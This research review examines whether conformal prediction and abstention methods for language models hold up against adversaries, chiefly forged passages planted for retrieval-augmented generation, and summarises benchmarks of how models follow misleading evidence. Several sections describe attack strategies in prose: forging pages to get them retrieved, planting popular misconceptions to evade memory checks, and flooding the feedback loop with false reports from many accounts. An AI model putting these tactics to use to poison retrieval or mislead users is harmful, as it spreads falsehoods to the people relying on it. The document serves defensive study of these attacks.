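None of these three studies measured coverage, and a changed answer need not mean lost coverage, since the right option can stay in the prediction set when it is no longer the model's top choice. Hu and Su's models are also small and no longer recent. Some evidence suggests that newer models have related weaknesses. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested models with misleading worked examples in the prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the facts instead of the examples in only 13.56% of cases. But following a pattern in worked examples differs from deferring to peers, so this is weak evidence about the coverage of a frontier model.

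### From peer messages to retrieved documents

The same calculation applies to RAG. If forged passages remove the right answer from more prediction sets than they add it to, coverage falls by the difference. As before, the operator fixes the threshold before the attacker writes anything. The attacker who ranked questions with a separate model may be the most relevant to RAG, since the author of a web page could use any available model to choose which questions to forge evidence for.

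Forged documents can change answers. *When Context Misleads* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, reports that Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly from memory but 42.0% when given misleading passages, even though the prompt told it to be sceptical of passages that might mislead. Like the peer studies, this measures the effect on answers, not on coverage.

The size of Hu and Su's losses does not apply to forged documents. Their peers gave no reasons, whereas a forged document can supply names, dates and an explanation, which could make it more persuasive. But their attacker wrote all six messages, while someone who adds one page to the web may have it retrieved alongside several genuine ones. The mixed-peer condition is a poor guide to that situation because, in Qu and colleagues' version, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each chose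 a different wrong option.

Two other results give some idea of what a single forged passage could do. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, one wrong peer had about half the effect of four on MMLU and three-fifths on SimpleQA, though no peer supported the right answer. Yigit-Sert mixed true and false passages, and found that GPT-4o abandoned 38% of its right answers when all three passages came from Wikipedia, 42% when one was false and 46% when two were. Each increase amounts to about three questions, so the trend is plausible but the effect of one forged passage is uncertain.

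A RAG operator would also calibrate differently, normally using questions that come with retrieved passages, some of them irrelevant or wrong, so the threshold would already allow for ordinary retrieval errors. Because the passages are part of the input, reweighting could then correct for a shift towards a kind of passage that the calibration set already contains, but not for a forgery unlike anything in it.

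Most RAG questions have no list of options, so the rule about single-option sets doesn't apply directly. The closest existing test is the distractor test by Chen and colleagues. Recalibration had a similar drawback there, restoring factuality but leaving many more answers empty.

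## Can conformal guarantees be made to hold against an adversary?

Conformal guarantees can hold against an adversary if something limits what the adversary can do. Robust conformal prediction assumes a limit on how much the adversary can change each input, and its guarantee holds even for the worst change within that limit. Another method needs no such limit, but it only controls the average error rate over many thousands of questions, and it relies on users to report the errors.

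### Enlarging the set by the worst possible change

Suppose the adversary cannot change any option's score by more than 0.10. As before, the score is 1 minus the model's probability for the option, and the threshold is 0.85. Option A is correct, and an attack lowers the model's probability for it from 0.20 to 0.12.

| Option | Score before the attack | Score after the attack | Score after the attack, minus 0.10 |
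|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| *Prediction set* | *A, B* | *B* | *A, B, C* |

Before the attack, the set contains two options, so a system that answers only when the set has one option abstains. The attack removes A from the set, so the system answers B, which is wrong. Robust conformal prediction subtracts 0.10 from every score before comparing it with the threshold. This brings A back into the set, and the system abstains again.

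The same reasoning covers every attack within the limit. The system receives only the altered input, but the original must be within the limit of it. The robust method gives each option the lowest score it could have on any input within that limit, so this score is never higher than the option's score on the original. Every option in the original's set is therefore also in the robust set. The original's set contains the right answer with probability at least 90%, so the robust set does too. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof for changes up to a fixed distance from the original, called the radius.

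They also prove the guarantee for a version that does the extra calculation in advance, so new questions need none. For each calibration example, the operator finds the highest score the right answer could get under any allowed change, then sets the threshold from these worst-case scores.

If the original's set has two or more options, the robust set does too, so an attack can't turn that abstention into an answer, but it can still turn an answer into an abstention. Suppose the model gives the right option a probability of 0.97 and another option 0.03. The robust set contains only the right option, because an option now needs a probability of at least 0.05 to be included. An attack that raises the second option's probability to 0.06 makes the system abstain. This doesn't violate the coverage guarantee, because the set still contains the right answer.

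### Four ways to bound the score

The hard part is finding a bound small enough to be useful. A bound of 1 is always valid, because a probability can't change by more than 1, but with that bound every set contains every option. Most of the research concerns images. The radii below are distances, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

*Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the model's scores. Noise makes two similar images hard to tell apart, so their average scores are close. The method works with any model, but it must run the model many times, and the average is only an estimate. The first smoothing method for conformal prediction, from 2021, didn't allow for the error in that estimate. Jeary and colleagues report that a later correction often makes the prediction sets contain every label.

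Jeary and colleagues use *neural-network verification*, which finds the range of outputs a network can produce across the whole range of allowed inputs. It handles several measures of distance. Exact calculations are very slow, and faster ones give looser bounds.

*Lipschitz-bounded networks* have a built-in limit on how fast their output can change. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use the bound

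change in score ≤ Lₙ × Lₛ × ε

where ε is the radius, Lₙ is the most the network's output can change per unit of change in the input, and Lₛ is the most the score can change per unit of change in the output. With Lₙ = 1, Lₛ = 2.5 and ε = 0.02, the operator subtracts 0.05 from every score. This takes almost no computation, but the network needs special training. Massena and colleagues also note that networks based on attention don't generally have such a limit, which rules out the usual design of language models.

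The fourth method, RCP1, needs only one noisy copy of each input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, bound the loss of coverage instead of the change in each score. The operator adds random noise once to every calibration image and once to the new image. The noisy images are still exchangeable, so ordinary calibration gives some coverage c when there is no attack. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, an attack of radius r leaves

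coverage ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r ÷ σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, an operator who wants 90% coverage under attack has to calibrate for 96.3%.

RCP1 gives up the containment property, so an attack can push the right answer out of a particular set. The guarantee holds only on average over the noise. The noise must also be fresh, because an adversary could break the guarantee if the noise were fixed.

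RCP1's prediction sets grow quickly as the radius increases. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, the average set had 3.7 labels at a radius of 0.25, 5.3 at 0.50 and all ten at 0.75. At 0.75, the operator would have to calibrate for 99.7% coverage. With the roughly 205 calibration images in this test, that requires a threshold ranked beyond the largest calibration score, so every label enters the set.

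The clearest comparison of cost is on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. The coverage target was 90%.

| Method | Radius | Labels in the average set | Measured coverage | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (a 2024 method called CAS) | 0.02 | 1,000 | 100% | 7.9 seconds |
| Verification | – | too slow to run | – | – |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | 0.02 | 111 | 97.4% | 0.012 seconds |
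| RCP1 | 0.06 | 14 | 92.1% | one run of the model |

The first three rows come from Massena and colleagues. They tested smoothing on only 500 images because it requires so much computation, but their own method gave similar results on a sample of that size (118.5 labels), so the small sample doesn't explain the gap. The RCP1 row comes from Zargarbashi and colleagues, who used a different network, so its advantage over the Lipschitz method is only a rough estimate. In a separate timing test with a larger model, RCP1 took 33 seconds for 1,000 ImageNet images, while an earlier smoothing method that produces sets of similar size took 71 minutes with 128 noisy copies per image.

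Even with RCP1, only 13.9% of prediction sets contained a single label, so a system that answered only in those cases would abstain on 86% of images when there was no attack.

An operator who prefers small prediction sets can keep ordinary conformal prediction and calculate how far an attack could lower its coverage. Massena and colleagues provide a method for this calculation that uses a separate set of labelled examples and covers every attack radius at once. They also found that two earlier attempts had mistakenly treated a quantity that depends on the calibration data as fixed.

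### Calibrating on attacked examples

Calibrating on attacked examples doesn't require bounding the score, but it keeps coverage near its target only for a limited range of attacks. Image experiments by Qian and Xing show that this range can be narrow.

They attacked an ordinarily trained vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with a coverage target of 90%. When they calibrated with pixel changes of up to 8/255, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for test attacks from 4/255 to 10/255. Calibrating at 16/255 moved this range of attacks to between 13/255 and 18/255. The average set contained 8.0 of the ten labels in the first case and about 8.5 in the second, so a system that needed a single label would nearly always abstain.

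Adversarial training made the sets much smaller but caused a different problem. The table shows coverage after calibration at 8/255.

| Training | Test attack of 2/255 | Test attack of 8/255 | Test attack of 14/255 | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | about 8 |
| Against attacks of 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 to 1.2 |

With the second network, an adversary could lower coverage by attacking more gently, which is the opposite of what Qian and Xing's theory predicts. A plausible explanation is that the network learned to use traces of the attack as clues to the label, since training, calibration and testing all used the same simple one-step attack. These figures also measure coverage against only that attack, so a better attack of the same strength could lower it further.

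### What is the radius of a forged passage?

The proofs for robust conformal prediction all assume a limit on how much the adversary changes the input, but a newly written passage has no original from which to measure that change. A radius large enough to include any possible text would allow the score to change by almost 1, so the prediction set would include every option.

A more natural limit is the number of hostile passages. Suppose the system retrieves k passages and the adversary controls at most m of them. If we measure the distance between two contexts by the number of passages that differ, the original context is at most m away from the one the system received, so the containment argument works unchanged. The adversary can write anything in those m passages. A forged page that pushes a genuine one out of the results counts as one replacement.

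The operator still has to bound how far a forgery can move the score. If a language model reads all the passages together, one forgery might move an answer's probability from nearly 1 to nearly 0. If the model instead reads each passage separately and the operator averages the probabilities, replacing one passage out of ten moves the average by at most 0.10, as in the example at the start of this section. With three passages, one forgery could move it by 0.33. At a threshold of 0.85, every option would then enter the set, and the system would always abstain.

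Another possibility is to use RCP1, which Zargarbashi and colleagues designed to work with any kind of noise and any set of allowed changes. The noise could be a random choice of passages. If a system reads one passage chosen at random from 20, a single forged passage would be chosen only 5% of the time, so calibrating for 95% coverage would keep coverage at 90% or higher under attack. However, Zargarbashi and colleagues tested only image tasks, and a system that reads one passage in 20 would often miss the relevant one, which would make its prediction sets large.

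Both designs depend on the operator's estimate of m. An adversary who can publish one page can often publish 50, and the operator can't tell from the calibration data how many of them the system will retrieve. Voting across passages, covered in a later section, depends on the same estimate.

### Learning the threshold from feedback

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, assume neither exchangeability nor a radius. Their method, ExAUL, keeps adjusting the threshold as users report whether the answers were right. Each round has four steps:

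1. The adversary chooses a question and its correct answer, using everything that happened in earlier rounds.
2. ExAUL draws a threshold at random from 1,000 candidates, favouring those that have done well so far.
3. The model writes an answer. If its confidence reaches the threshold, the user sees the answer. Otherwise the system replies "I don't know".
4. The user marks any answer as right or wrong, and ExAUL updates the chances of drawing each threshold.

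The adversary doesn't know which threshold ExAUL will draw in the current round. If it did, it could choose a question whose wrong answer barely passes that threshold.

ExAUL gives every outcome a loss that depends on the target selective risk α and a weight λ. Lee and colleagues set λ to √T, where T is the number of rounds. The last column uses α = 0.1 and T = 10,000.

| Outcome | Loss | Example |
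|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | λ ÷ (1 + λ) | 0.99 |
| Abstention | (1 + λα) ÷ (1 + λ) | 0.11 |

The loss for an abstention is about 11% of the loss for a wrong answer, so this is close to Chow's rule with c = α. Unlike Chow's rule, ExAUL doesn't need an accurate probability. It learns from experience which threshold gives a low total loss.

*Regret* is ExAUL's total loss minus the total loss of the best single threshold, chosen with hindsight. One candidate threshold is so high that the system always abstains. The best threshold does at least as well as that one, so ExAUL's total loss can exceed the loss from always abstaining by at most the regret. Let N be the number of answers and W the number of wrong ones. Writing out the two totals and cancelling the common terms gives

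W − αN ≤ (N + (1 + λ) × regret) ÷ λ

The left side is the number of wrong answers beyond the target. ExAUL's regret grows in proportion to √T, and so does the whole right side when λ = √T. Over time, the excess therefore becomes a negligible fraction of the answers, as long as the system keeps answering a steady share of the questions.

The limit on selective risk can take many questions to get close to the target. If the target is 10% and the system answers 70% of questions, Lee and colleagues' theorem limits selective risk, with 95% confidence, to 20.5% after 30,000 questions and to 11.8% after a million.

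ExAUL learns much faster by using each result to evaluate many thresholds at once. If a confidence of 0.8 passes a threshold of 0.6, it would also have passed every lower threshold, so the user's verdict also applies to those. If the system abstains, it would also have abstained at every higher threshold. This reduces the regret bound by a factor of about √1,000, or 32, compared with learning about one threshold at a time.

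### ExAUL under shift and attack

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-8B on two question sets, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. A smaller model simulated the user and compared each answer with the answer key. Its judgments matched human labels 91.7% of the time.

When the questions switched abruptly from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, ExAUL kept selective risk under control, while the risk rose sharply for a version that learned about one threshold at a time. Results were worse when most questions were hard. The table shows GPT-5.4's selective risk after 60,000 questions, with a target of 10%.

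| Share of harder questions | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed throughout | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| All at the end | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |

In tests with both models, selective risk was about 16 to 21% on the harder set and 5 to 7% on the easier one, regardless of how the two were mixed. A user who asks only hard questions can therefore get about twice the target error rate even when the average meets the target.

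In the most adversarial test, a language model saw ExAUL's past decisions and chose questions to defeat it. The attacker began with only hard questions, and ExAUL responded by abstaining often. The attacker then mixed questions that the answering model got wrong with high confidence and questions that it got right with low confidence. Selective risk stayed below the target over 15,000 rounds, but the target was a lenient 20%. The attacker chose questions and answers but didn't forge any documents.

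### What if users believe the forgery?

In principle, ExAUL's guarantee also covers forged documents of any length, because it holds for every sequence of inputs and confidence scores. But it limits only the number of errors that users report. In the experiments, the simulated user had the answer key, whereas a real user may have read the same forged page as the system and so miss the error.

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and users report 800 of them as wrong. The reported selective risk is 8%, below a 10% target. If another 1,500 of the answers repeat a forgery that users believe, the true selective risk is 23%. The guarantee still holds for the reported risk, so nothing alerts the operator. Users' false approvals also push ExAUL toward thresholds that let the forgery through.

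An adversary with enough accounts could also make ExAUL abstain more by marking right answers as wrong. Checking a random sample of answers against independent sources would help with both problems, but the operator would then have to pay for labels, which ExAUL was meant to avoid.

### Certifying one kind of shift at a time

An operator who can label examples of a new kind of input can certify a threshold for it directly. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) does this for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which topic a customer's message is about. The certificate covers a kind of input, which the paper calls a regime, only if the operator has labelled calibration examples that are exchangeable with future inputs of that kind. The paper states that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

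The method, Learn-then-Test, tries thresholds in a fixed order from strict to permissive. It checks whether selective risk is below the target at each one, using the same kind of binomial bound as Geifman and El-Yaniv. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which has a probability of at most 10% here. This bound holds even though selective risk can rise as well as fall when the threshold changes.

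Saeed and colleagues calibrated on familiar tasks and two example shifts, then tested on nine other shifted sets. These included new subjects, changes in how often each option was correct, and requests that fitted none of the options. They used a smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters and a larger one with 4 billion. Each had three training runs, which gave 27 tests per model. The table shows the results for a target selective risk of 10%.

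| Rule | Smaller model: answer rate, selective risk, tests over target | Larger model: answer rate, selective risk, tests over target |
|---|---|---|
| Answer if the conformal set has one option | 53.6%, 24.5%, 14 | 73.8%, 12.1%, 9 |
| Certified threshold on the highest probability | 43.4%, 16.0%, 15 | 55.5%, 7.7%, 5 |
| Certified threshold on a learned risk score | 37.9%, 6.4%, 5 | 55.8%, 4.8%, 3 |

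The learned score combines several signs of uncertainty, including the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones. It clearly helped, but it still missed the target in some tests, as expected outside the certified regimes. Saeed and colleagues' full system also tries to detect unfamiliar inputs and apply a stricter threshold to them. This addition made little difference, and the system missed the target in 4 tests with the smaller model and 6 with the larger one. At a 5% target, it had no violations, but only because it abstained on nearly every shifted input.

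Sometimes no threshold can help. On two of the new subjects, the smaller model was wrong in 30 to 60% of the decisions that ranked in its top 5% by confidence. In a further test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so every remaining answer was wrong. The full system abstained in only about 40% of these cases with either model. The larger model's rate ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs.

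None of these shifts came from an adversary. An adversary could also make a forged passage resemble the documents in a certified regime. An operator who discovers an attack can label examples of it and certify a new threshold, but that certificate holds only until the adversary changes the attack.

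## Do language models abstain when the evidence is false instead of missing?

The guarantees in the previous sections take a model's scores as given, but a model might also notice false evidence itself and decline to answer. In the most direct test of this, small models almost always abstained when the documents lacked an answer, but often answered when one passage supported a false answer. Larger models have shown related weaknesses in other tests, though none measured quite the same thing.

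### Why a sufficiency check misses a false passage

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supplies a plausible answer. They contrast this with entailment, which requires the context to support one particular answer. A sufficiency check is a natural basis for abstention because, unlike an entailment check, it can run before the system has a candidate answer.

Language models can do this check well. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example, then asked it to label 115 pairs of questions and contexts that people had already labelled. It labelled 93% correctly without seeing the correct answers. Searching each context for the correct answer labelled only 81% correctly, and an operator can't run that search without an answer key.

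However, as the first section explained, even a perfect rater would pass the forged biography that credits Anne Archer with Tami Lynn's song. False sources can also pass without an attacker. Joren and colleagues found that some wrong answers in sufficient contexts arose because the source disagreed with the reference answer.

A sufficiency check can turn a safe abstention into a wrong answer. Suppose the retrieved passages don't mention who sang the song, so the rater labels them insufficient and the system abstains. If an adversary adds a forged passage naming a singer, the label changes to "sufficient" and the system answers. One rater that Joren and colleagues tested also splits a long context into chunks and labels the whole context sufficient if any chunk is. It could therefore miss a contradiction between a forged passage in one chunk and a genuine one in another, even though the definition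 classes contradictory contexts as insufficient.

The models Joren and colleagues tested still answered 35 to 62% of questions with insufficient context correctly, through memory, inference or luck, so the researchers don't recommend abstaining on all of them. Their method feeds the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence into a simple statistical model that predicts errors, and the system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10%. The method is sensible when evidence is missing, but a persuasive forgery can both get the context labeled sufficient and raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

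Retrieved text also seems to make models less cautious. In the same study, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o's barely changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Much of this drop is desirable, since retrieval is meant to supply answers. But these 2024 models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the context was insufficient and they should have abstained.

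### The same question with four kinds of evidence

Setiawan built the GRAB-RAG benchmark, released in August 2026, to separate missing evidence from misleading evidence. It keeps each question fixed and changes the five passages in its context. Half of the 1,000 questions come from Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough, and half from HotpotQA, which often requires combining facts from two passages.

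| Condition | Passages | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | five genuine passages that support the answer, with repeats | answer |
| Degraded | three such passages, two related ones without the answer | answer |
| Missing | five related passages without the answer | abstain |
| Misleading | one passage altered to support a wrong answer, four related ones without the answer | abstain |

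Setiawan compared the missing and misleading conditions only on the 532 questions that allowed a clean alteration. Any difference between the conditions must therefore come from the passages.

Setiawan tested Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and tried five policies for deciding when to abstain. The simplest is an instruction to answer only from the passages. "Told to abstain" adds an instruction to abstain if the passages don't contain enough information. "Reason first" has the model think step by step about whether they contain enough. The remaining two policies also have the model answer from memory, without any passages. The memory comparison abstains if that answer differs from the one based on the passages, and the contradiction check abstains if any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

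| Policy | Missing: answered | Misleading: answered | Supportive: answered | Supportive: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Told to abstain | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | – |
| Reason first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Memory comparison | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

Each figure is an average over three models and two question sets. The last column covers only questions that the model got right under "told to abstain", so it has no entry for that policy.

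Under every policy, each model answered more often with misleading evidence than with missing evidence, on both question sets. When told to abstain, the models answered almost no questions with missing evidence but 41.6% with misleading evidence. That second rate ranged from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of the answers given with misleading evidence, 63% repeated the planted falsehood, 3% were right, and the rest were wrong in some other way.

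The instruction to abstain lowered the rate from 58.2%. With supportive evidence, however, it also turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 173 of those answers had been right. The last column doesn't show this loss. Reasoning first improved safety by another four points but lost more right answers.

### Could the models have known?

These models had little chance of recognising most of the falsehoods, because from memory alone they correctly answered only 12.0% of the questions that had an altered passage. A model that has never learned who sang the song has little basis for choosing between a fluent passage about Anne Archer and one about Tami Lynn. No rule based only on the passage could accept the genuine version and reject a perfect forgery. The 41.6% is therefore due more to the limits of judging evidence from the passage alone than to carelessness by the models. Setiawan similarly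 concludes that prompts of this kind test whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

The models answered 79.0% of questions with degraded evidence but only 41.6% with misleading evidence. They may have answered less often because they noticed that something was wrong, or because they had less support, since the degraded context has three supporting passages and the misleading context has only one. GRAB-RAG can't separate these explanations because it has no condition with one genuine passage among four unhelpful ones.

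The same doubt applies to the gap between the two question sets. When told to abstain, the models answered 62.9% of misleading cases from Natural Questions and 20.3% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a false name is easier to notice when it breaks a chain of facts. However, each HotpotQA question has two supporting passages, and the misleading context includes only an altered version of one. Some of those contexts may have been insufficient even if the passage had not been altered.

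Badly altered passages don't explain the main result. Setiawan checked 200 altered passages by hand and judged 13% to be broken, such as one that said Indonesia had fought a brewery. Excluding these raised the answer rate slightly, from 33.0% to 34.1% averaged over all five policies.

### Checking the passage against the model's memory

The two policies that use the model's memory cut the answer rate on misleading evidence by about two thirds. However, the memory comparison also discarded half of the correct answers when the evidence was genuine.

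To see why, suppose the model wrongly remembers another singer and the retriever returns the genuine biography of Tami Lynn. The two answers conflict, and the system cannot determine which is wrong, so it abstains. The check therefore discards genuine passages when the model's memory is wrong, which is when retrieval is most useful.

The memory comparison also loses right answers when the wording differs, because it measures how many words the two answers share. The contradiction check avoids this problem by using a separate entailment model to compare each passage with the remembered answer. With supportive evidence, it lost 31.0% of right answers, compared with 49.8% for the memory comparison. But with degraded evidence it lost 51.4%, nearly as many as the memory comparison (55.7%).

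Both policies ignore a remembered answer if the model's confidence in it is below 50 out of 100. This safeguard rarely applied, because the models gave their remembered answers an average confidence of 91. On HotpotQA, however, Phi abstained on 95% of questions when it had no passages, so there was usually no remembered answer to compare. As a result, the memory comparison lowered its answer rate on misleading evidence only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

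Setiawan then ran the contradiction check with the correct answer in place of the one the model remembered. For Llama on Natural Questions, the share of right answers lost with supportive evidence dropped from 30.5% to 1.1%, so most of that loss came from errors in the remembered answers. The answer rate on misleading evidence stayed about the same (7.4% and 6.9%). With degraded evidence, the check still lost 58.3% of right answers, perhaps because the entailment model misclassified unhelpful passages as contradictions.

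No deployed system has the correct answer available, and Setiawan presents both policies as diagnostic tools rather than defences. Both policies fail if the model remembers the same falsehood that the passage contains, because there is then no conflict to detect. An adversary could exploit this by planting a popular misconception.

### Tampering with one, two or three passages

Fasolino's September 2026 study varied the amount of false evidence. Each run compared the model's answer from three untouched passages with its answer after software had altered some of them. The main measure counts the questions that the model answered correctly before the tampering but not after it. The figures below therefore include both abstentions and wrong answers.

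| Passages altered | Runs | Right answers lost (95% interval) | Abstained | Repeated a false value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% (0.0 to 1.3) | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% (25.0 to 47.6) | 34.8% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% (40.1 to 66.5) | 46.0% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% (51.5 to 92.0) | 62.9% | 15.2% |

The loss of right answers rose from 0.4% to 72.0%, and much of this loss came from the model abstaining on questions it could otherwise have answered. With three altered passages, it abstained in 62.9% of runs and repeated a false value in only 15.2%. This result is closer to forced abstention than to a forced answer.

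This result is compatible with GRAB-RAG, where false evidence made models abstain less, because Setiawan compared false evidence with missing evidence and Fasolino compared it with genuine evidence. A false passage seems to give a model more reason to answer than no evidence does, but less than genuine evidence does.

Fasolino's alterations also left inconsistencies that may have made the model more likely to abstain. In an earlier round of the experiment, one answer reported that the context placed the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany". A more careful forger could remove such clues, and the model might then abstain less often and give more wrong answers. Fasolino lists this as a question for future work.

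Some abstentions were unsafe because they repeated the false value. Of the answers that repeated a false value, 57.6% also declined to commit, typically by quoting the value and then saying that the context was insufficient. Based on the figures in the table, roughly one in five abstentions after tampering repeated a false value. A program that looks for phrases such as "not enough information" would count these answers as successful abstentions, even though the user has read the false claim.

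The sample is small because the many runs come from one compressed model and the same 37 questions with different alterations. Fasolino also wrote ten of the passages.

The rows of the table also contain different mixes of questions, because the software could alter a passage only if it found something suitable to change. The model abstained in 31.3% of the runs with no alterations (the top row), but in only 12.2% of a separate set of runs with untouched passages, so the top row must contain a higher proportion of questions on which the model abstains anyway. Comparing each question with its own untouched version reduces this problem, but the mix of questions could still explain some of the rise from row to row.

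The study replaces an earlier version that had a programming error. The software altered one passage even in the published baseline, where it was supposed to alter none. Fasolino also withdrew a ranking of which kinds of alteration do the most damage, because the software often altered fewer passages than intended. For one kind, it altered all three intended passages in only 6% of cases.

Another withdrawn claim from the earlier version was that unsupported answers became rarer under attack. The measure counted every abstention as a supported answer, so the score improved only because the model abstained more.

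### Larger models and flawed evidence

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. "Refusal" here means abstaining because the information is flawed, rather than because a request is harmful. The benchmark started from questions that strong models could answer and introduced six kinds of flaws. Some flaws were so slight that a good model should still answer, while the others called for abstention.

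A model got credit for abstaining only if it also named the right kind of flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with a single document, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with several documents, at 47.4%.

These scores make the models look worse at abstaining than they are. When a single document had the wrong level of detail for the question, the models named the flaw correctly only 7.6% of the time on average, but in another 82% of cases they abstained and gave missing information as the reason. Both responses protect the user from a wrong answer, so the rate at which models answered when they should have abstained is a more useful measure of safety.

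| Flaw | Answered, single document | Answered, several documents |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 11.5% | 56.9% |
| Contradiction | 12.3% | 44.2% |
| Ambiguity | 50.1% | 32.4% |
| False premise in the question | 4.3% | 11.9% |
| Wrong level of detail | 5.7% | 52.8% |
| Question asks for an opinion or prediction | 9.5% | 33.3% |

When given several documents, as is normal in RAG, the models on average answered more than half of the questions whose answer was missing. They also answered 44.2% of the questions whose evidence contradicted itself, as it would if a forgery arrived alongside a genuine passage. But they abstained on 45.9% of the questions they should have answered, so answering too readily was not their only error.

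With a single document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions on which it should have abstained. But it also abstained on more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, so the first figure alone is misleading. Allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of extra thinking changed its score by less than one percentage point.

None of the six flaws that RefusalBench tests is a consistent falsehood. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the benchmark and still accept the forged biography of Anne Archer, which is clear, complete and free of contradictions, and answers the question at the right level of detail.

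Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave false documents to large models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They asked the models whether various medical treatments work and supplied one document with each question. The table shows how often GPT-5 agreed with the medical evidence when the question was worded neutrally.

| Document supplied | General treatments | COVID-19 treatments |
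|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful, written by people | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Forged, most damaging type | 2.6% | 31.1% |

On general treatments, a single forged document changed almost every correct response. GPT-5 could usually give the right answer, as the first row shows, so a lack of knowledge can't be the main explanation. It was misled less often on COVID-19, and Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models more heavily to resist misinformation on that subject.

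The study is limited as evidence about abstention. It scored only whether a response took the correct side, so we can't tell from the 2.6% how many of the other responses were wrong and how many were noncommittal. It also covered just 49 questions, 27 of them about general treatments. Supplying only one document is a harsh test, since Amirshahi and colleagues found that models could stay accurate when helpful evidence was also present.

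### Clinical trials of a bowling ball

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested models on evidence that any model ought to doubt. They took 203 questions about clinical trial results and replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. This produced 809 altered questions.

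The nine models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.1-405B and a 7-billion-parameter model trained for medicine. Each had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or answer "uncertain". The models were often uncertain about the absurd treatments when they had no trial reports, but with the reports they answered much as they had for the real treatments. Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, the absurd treatments raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

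Mo and colleagues found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 outputs, but the automated judge counted a response as a refusal only if it avoided the question. The models did sometimes answer "uncertain", which was the closest thing to abstention in this test.

The models occasionally expressed doubt in their written reasoning. In one output, a model questioned whether a study that used cocaine in HIV treatment was reliable. In another, a model explained away a SIM card as some kind of flat material that the body might absorb. But once the trial reports were in the prompt, up to 80% of outputs about toxic substances showed no hesitation.

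A case study by Mo and colleagues suggests how this might happen. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activations to distinguish medical treatments from everyday objects, then used it to track the word "toaster" through altered trial reports. After about six mentions, the word's activations consistently looked like those for a treatment. Inserting the word into random medical text did not produce the full effect. The study covered one word in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, so it is only a hint about the mechanism.

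Whether the models failed this test is debatable. The questions ask what the studies show, and a person could accurately report that patients did better in the bowling-ball group without believing it. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually be faithful to their context, and they don't prescribe how models should respond to every absurd study. They object that the models answered confidently with no caveat. A reader who asks about a treatment probably wants to know whether it works, and would want to be told that the evidence makes no sense.

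GRAB-RAG couldn't show whether models use their own knowledge to doubt altered passages, because Setiawan's small models mostly didn't know the right answers. The models in this test surely knew enough to doubt that mustard gas is a medicine, but most of the time they didn't use that knowledge. Mo and colleagues tried warning two small models by giving them a list of implausible claims that another model had flagged. Both became slightly more uncertain but still tended to follow the evidence.

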